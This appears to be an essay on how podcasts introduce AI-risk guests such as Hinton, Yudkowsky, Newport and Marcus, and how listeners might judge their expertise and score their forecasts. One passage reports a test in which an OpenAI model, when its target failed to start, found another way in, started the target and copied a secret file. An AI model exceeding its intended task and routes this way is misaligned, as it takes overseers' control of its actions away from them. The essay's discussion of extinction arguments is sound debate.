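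If Hinton's "completely obvious" meant 95% confidence that radiologists would be redundant by 2026, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.95² = 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. But the score depends on what he was predicting. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he later said he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026, he told Big Technology, in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, that he had predicted radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years. AI could become better than people at reading scans while hospitals still employed people to read them, so the two versions could get different scores.

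The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Gans argues that predicting what AI would be able to do with a scan was within Hinton's expertise. Whether to stop training radiologists also depends on many things outside it, such as what else radiologists do and who is responsible for a mistake. A host could draw the same distinction by asking an AI scientist which part of a recommendation rests on computer science.

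Judging Hinton by this forecast alone would be unfair, because people remember it for being wrong. He also bet his career on neural networks when most of his field thought they would fail, and he was right. His record suggests that he understands unusually well what neural networks can learn, but may be less good at predicting how quickly the world will change as a result, a skill that matters a great deal for a forecast about superintelligence.

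### Eliezer Yudkowsky and two hosts

Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s and founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has no degree or professorship for a host to mention when introducing him.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, avoided the problem in 2023 by introducing Yudkowsky only by name and then asking about an article he had just written for *Time* magazine. This suits an audience that already knows the guest, but newcomers have to judge him entirely by what he says. They had about four hours of conversation to do so, and Patel argued back for much of it.

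The producers of The Ezra Klein Show, a *New York Times* podcast with a much broader audience, gave listeners more help when Yudkowsky appeared in October 2025. They called him "a pioneer of A.I. safety research" who had started warning about the technology decades ago and had influenced many leading figures. Both statements are fair, but a person can be early and influential and still be wrong. Early warnings may still impress listeners. In Güngör and colleagues' experiment with biographies, having researched a topic for longer raised trust slightly more than any other fact.

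Klein asked good questions for a non-specialist. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's book was not called "If anyone builds it, there is a one to four per cent chance everybody dies", and asked why Yudkowsky thought disaster so likely. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would get what it most wanted, which would not be people living happily ever after. He compared humans to ants that builders kill on a building site without meaning to. The comparison is easy to follow, which may make listeners feel able to judge the argument. But it assumes that the AI would care about people as little as builders care about ants, which is the point his critics dispute.

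Klein also asked what Yudkowsky would say to people who thought AI progress was slowing down. Yudkowsky joked that he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". He said he had been worried since 2003, when nobody could train large neural networks. He may have meant that his argument never depended on the current type of AI. If so, his point was relevant to whether superintelligence is possible, but Klein had asked whether it was close, and the answer gave listeners no evidence about that.

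Listeners who shared Yudkowsky's worry disagreed about how well he did. Some thought the interview was close to ideal for newcomers. Others said he answered questions with analogies that seemed unrelated, and one reported that a friend who was a fan of Klein had been completely lost. One thought Yudkowsky did better in longer interviews, where he had time to explain his assumptions, while another said he was clear in writing but not on podcasts. These are only a few comments, but they suggest that some listeners judged him by how clearly he talked, which is a weak sign of how much he knows.

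Inviting Yudkowsky did not mean that Klein agreed with him. In an interview two months later, transcribed in StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), Klein said he took the possibility of extinction seriously but did not believe an AI would suddenly make itself all-powerful, because there was too much friction in the world. He was more worried that people would gradually hand over control. People who heard only the October episode could have learned from his questions that he had doubts, but not what he had concluded.

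### Do sceptical guests pass the same tests?

Cal Newport, a computer science professor best known for his books on concentration and work, answered Yudkowsky on his own podcast later that autumn. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, Newport played clips from Klein's interview to set out Yudkowsky's argument, then spent most of the discussion rebutting it. Yudkowsky was not there to reply, and Newport's co-host did not argue Yudkowsky's side.

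Newport objected to the remark about the lawn and listed his credentials, which include a doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several years of writing about AI for a leading magazine. These are better than Yudkowsky's by most formal standards, but Newport's research has mainly concerned how networks of computers coordinate, so his expertise is only partly relevant. He also said that most computer scientists think the usual account of how superintelligence would arise is nonsense, but he cited no survey. Like the chemist, he asked the audience to take his word for what other specialists believe.

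Some of Newport's explanation was useful. Yudkowsky had told Klein about a test in which one of OpenAI's models was supposed to break into a computer. The target failed to start, so the model found another way in, started it and copied the secret file. Newport pointed out that many web pages explain what to do when a server is down, and argued that the model was probably imitating them, not trying to escape. Both men accepted the facts but interpreted them differently. Klein's listeners heard only Yudkowsky's interpretation, and most of them could not have thought of Newport's themselves.

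Newport also said that AI models were levelling out, that they could not write useful professional software from scratch, and that making them larger no longer improved them much. A year later, this looks badly wrong. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that public models could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

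One of Newport's arguments has also failed. He said that a model trained on human writing couldn't design an AI better than any human design, because it would need to have seen examples, and none exist. By the same reasoning, AI could not prove theorems that no human had proved, but it did so repeatedly in 2026. These failures show that a sceptical professor can be as overconfident as the people he criticises, though they don't show that superintelligence would kill anyone.

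Other sceptical guests have appeared under very general labels. *The American Prospect*, an American political magazine, called an episode of its podcast *Organized Money* "An AI Expert Explains the Hype" (Dayen and Stoller, 2026). The guest was Gary Marcus, who trained as a cognitive scientist, has written many books about AI, and has long argued that neural networks alone will not produce reliable intelligence. The hosts, who mostly write about monopolies and economic policy, said they discussed how the technology still felt "stuck in the mud" and the recent hype about its mathematical breakthroughs. The episode came out on 18 August 2026, three weeks before OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

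The title described the guest as an expert and his subject as hype, so it settled the dispute before the interview began. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, did much the same on the website Quillette, but at least attributed the verdict to the guest. Kaplan is a veteran in the sense that he studied AI in the 1970s and later founded a company that made pen-operated computers. That doesn't show whether he has studied today's models or the incidents he discussed in which AI agents went out of control.

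The Ezra Klein Show has presented several kinds of guest. *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) featured Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor of computer science who directs a centre on technology policy and argues that AI is a "normal" technology. Those details were unusually informative because they matched his main subject, how societies adapt to new technology. Ten days earlier, in *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), the producers introduced Gates as a pioneering technologist who co-founded Microsoft and chairs a large foundation. Gates fears catastrophic cyber attacks, bioterrorism and mass unemployment. He knows a lot about software companies and global health, but his fame is not evidence that he can forecast unemployment.

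A regular listener to Klein's show therefore heard a worried guest and a sceptical one within a fortnight. The two interviews give a better picture of the dispute than either does alone, but they don't show how many specialists take each side.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Because Yudkowsky has few formal credentials, people who defer to him rely heavily on his reputation for having been right early. Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's record does not justify special trust. Garfinkel, who also researches AI risk and thinks it deserves very serious attention, worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom because they respected him.

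Garfinkel considered two of his examples fairly clear. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010, and thought they would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected that his own small team would create an AI that surpassed humans, and that this would happen between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

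Other examples were more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined that a small team in a basement could have a few key insights and write an AI that could then improve itself with little computing power. He suggested that economic output might plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data. Garfinkel thought the following decade had favoured Hanson's view, although Hanson had not foreseen modern neural networks either. Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps.

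Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked, said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better, and put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%. After a long discussion, he added links to his reflections on what the post got right and wrong and to a clarification of one of the technical criticisms.

How a critic selects a forecaster's mistakes matters. Suppose a good forecaster and a poor one each make 30 predictions, and the good one gets 6 wrong while the poor one gets 18 wrong. A critic could write the same post about either of them, listing six embarrassing mistakes. The list is informative only if readers know how many predictions the critic looked through, or if the mistakes are ones a good forecaster would rarely make. Garfinkel's case rests mostly on the second point, because all his examples involve dramatic claims that Yudkowsky made with great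 confidence.

Yudkowsky also had an important success that the post was not designed to weigh. He worried about superintelligence long before most AI researchers did, and some of the most distinguished now share his concern. Hinton admitted to Bartlett that he had been slow to see the danger. Agreement from people Yudkowsky influenced adds less evidence than it seems to, for the reasons Goldman gave. Hinton's agreement probably adds more, because he had his own technical reason. He became worried when he realised that digital systems can share what they learn far more efficiently than people can.

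Garfinkel wrote that many people in the field were no longer convinced by arguments for a very sudden take-off. By late 2026, however, several forecasters considered a rapid intelligence explosion likely within a few years. They expect it to happen in huge data centres, not in a basement, so Yudkowsky was still wrong about the computing power needed. But he may have been closer to the truth about speed than he seemed in 2022.

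### Who has standing to speak?

In 2025 an appeal for donations to MIRI led to a public exchange about whether Yudkowsky knew enough about deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to be worth listening to. A critic said that Yudkowsky struggled with the field's basic concepts and had never acknowledged some confident mistakes, including one about Japanese monetary policy.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the dismissals of some experts prove little, because you can find somebody with credentials who will say almost anything. The defender said people who want to defer to experts should look at the balance of expert opinion, and described it as fairly split. Many respected researchers, the defender said, think Yudkowsky is worth hearing, including Hinton. The critic answered that this changed the subject, because Hinton had endorsed the general worry about extinction but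 had said nothing about Yudkowsky's technical competence.

The critic was right to separate the two questions, because a listener might reasonably believe that AI could be very dangerous and still doubt a particular guest's account of how neural networks work. But Yudkowsky's technical competence matters more when he explains why a model behaved as it did in a test than when he argues, as Hinton also does, that people have never had to control something cleverer than themselves.

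The defender also thought that disagreement among experts was itself alarming. Nuclear physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, because they understand it. If AI researchers' predictions range from safety to extinction, they probably don't understand what they are building. The disagreement is a good reason for caution, and a listener can appreciate that without knowing who is right, but it doesn't show that the higher estimates are more accurate.

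Someone else in the exchange rejected the appeal to consensus altogether. This person said that from 2005 to 2015 most experts thought superintelligence was too far away to worry about, yet anyone who followed the arguments could see that the risk was serious. That may be true of people able to assess the arguments, but a novice who ignored the experts in 2010 would have needed some way to tell this warning from all the others that proved unfounded.

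### Can anyone score a forecast of extinction?

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of a company that aims to automate work, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book neither stated its premises clearly nor offered a theory that anyone could test against data. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. If today's models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the models are not yet powerful enough for the danger to show.

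The complaint has some force, because humanity's survival so far gives a listener no reason to prefer Hinton's, Yudkowsky's or LeCun's view. On all three views, humanity was certain to survive this long, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence. If Yudkowsky turns out to be right, no listeners will be alive to judge him by the outcome.

But a claim can be hard to test and still be true. Before anyone has built a new kind of bridge, an engineer can have good reason to think it will collapse. The optimistic view is also hard to test, since nobody can check in advance that people will stay in control of a superintelligence. One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the exchange about MIRI argued that the burden of proof should fall at least equally on those who want to build a superintelligence. That argument is about how much risk to accept, though, and doesn't make any estimate of the risk more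 reliable.

A host can get round part of the problem by asking what the guest expects to happen first, since anyone will be able to check those predictions before long. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, did this with Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after, but he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

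Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed. They differed mainly over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. The table shows the Brier scores their forecasts would earn, where lower is better, using 50% for Kokotajlo for simplicity.

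| Outcome | Kokotajlo (50%) | Erdil (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion before 2029 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| No explosion before 2029 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Even then, a listener would learn little from the result. Suppose the listener initially thinks the two forecasters' figures are equally likely to be the better one. An explosion is 2.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's figure as on Erdil's, so if it happened, the listener should be about 71% confident in Kokotajlo's. The absence of an explosion is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's figure, so if it didn't happen, the listener should be about 62% confident in Erdil's. It would take many such predictions to show who is the better forecaster.

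### Forecasts that change after the interview

Forecasts about AI also go out of date quickly. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its own much earlier. Every forecaster in the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development a lot. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

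Patel announced a similar change of mind three days later. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. Hinton had told Bartlett in June 2025 that superintelligence was probably 10 to 20 years away, but might be much closer or as much as 50 years away.

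These changes are partly to the forecasters' credit, since a forecaster who never revises is probably ignoring evidence. They also show that the earlier figures were less reliable than they may have sounded. Someone who plays an old episode hears the old figure stated just as confidently, with no sign that the guest has dropped it. A host could add a note to the episode when a guest publishes a new forecast.

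Patel interviewed Yudkowsky as a host in 2023, but by 2026 people were treating Patel's own opinions about AI as news. Years of talking to leading researchers have made him better informed than almost any other interviewer. He also resembles Grundmann's Max, who got his mathematics from a brilliant friend, although Patel clearly does much more of his own reasoning. His agreement with the researchers he interviews is weaker evidence than an independent investigation would be, because he formed his views partly by listening to them.

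### What AI researchers think, and whom the public trusts

Listeners could use a survey of specialists to judge how typical a guest's views are. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is therefore well within the normal range for the field, whereas Yudkowsky's near-certainty is unusual.

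The survey predates the rapid advances of 2026, and opinions may have shifted a good deal since. Most of the researchers invited did not answer, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. Publishing research on AI also doesn't make someone a good forecaster. As a group, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't expect machines to be able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. The two questions are so similar that a gap of 69 years suggests many of the answers were guesses.

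The American public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 56% of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, compared with 15% of the experts. But more than half of each group had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, or that the government would regulate it effectively.

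These answers suggest that an executive from an AI company starts with a disadvantage that an independent professor may not share, and that guests who are worried about AI may have an advantage. In Güngör and colleagues' experiment on abortion, agreement with a researcher raised people's trust about as much as good qualifications did. If the same is true of AI, a concerned audience will find Hinton or Yudkowsky more expert than an equally qualified sceptic, while enthusiasts will find the sceptic more expert. The effect could well be smaller for AI, because abortion is a more divisive subject.

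Everyday use of AI may make listeners less likely to believe a guest who warns about it. Klein thinks that the more people use AI for ordinary jobs such as homework or tidying a desk, the less they can believe that it might kill everyone. A chatbot's good advice about a desk is poor evidence of what a far more powerful system would do, but listeners have seen it for themselves, and they weigh the guest's warning against it.
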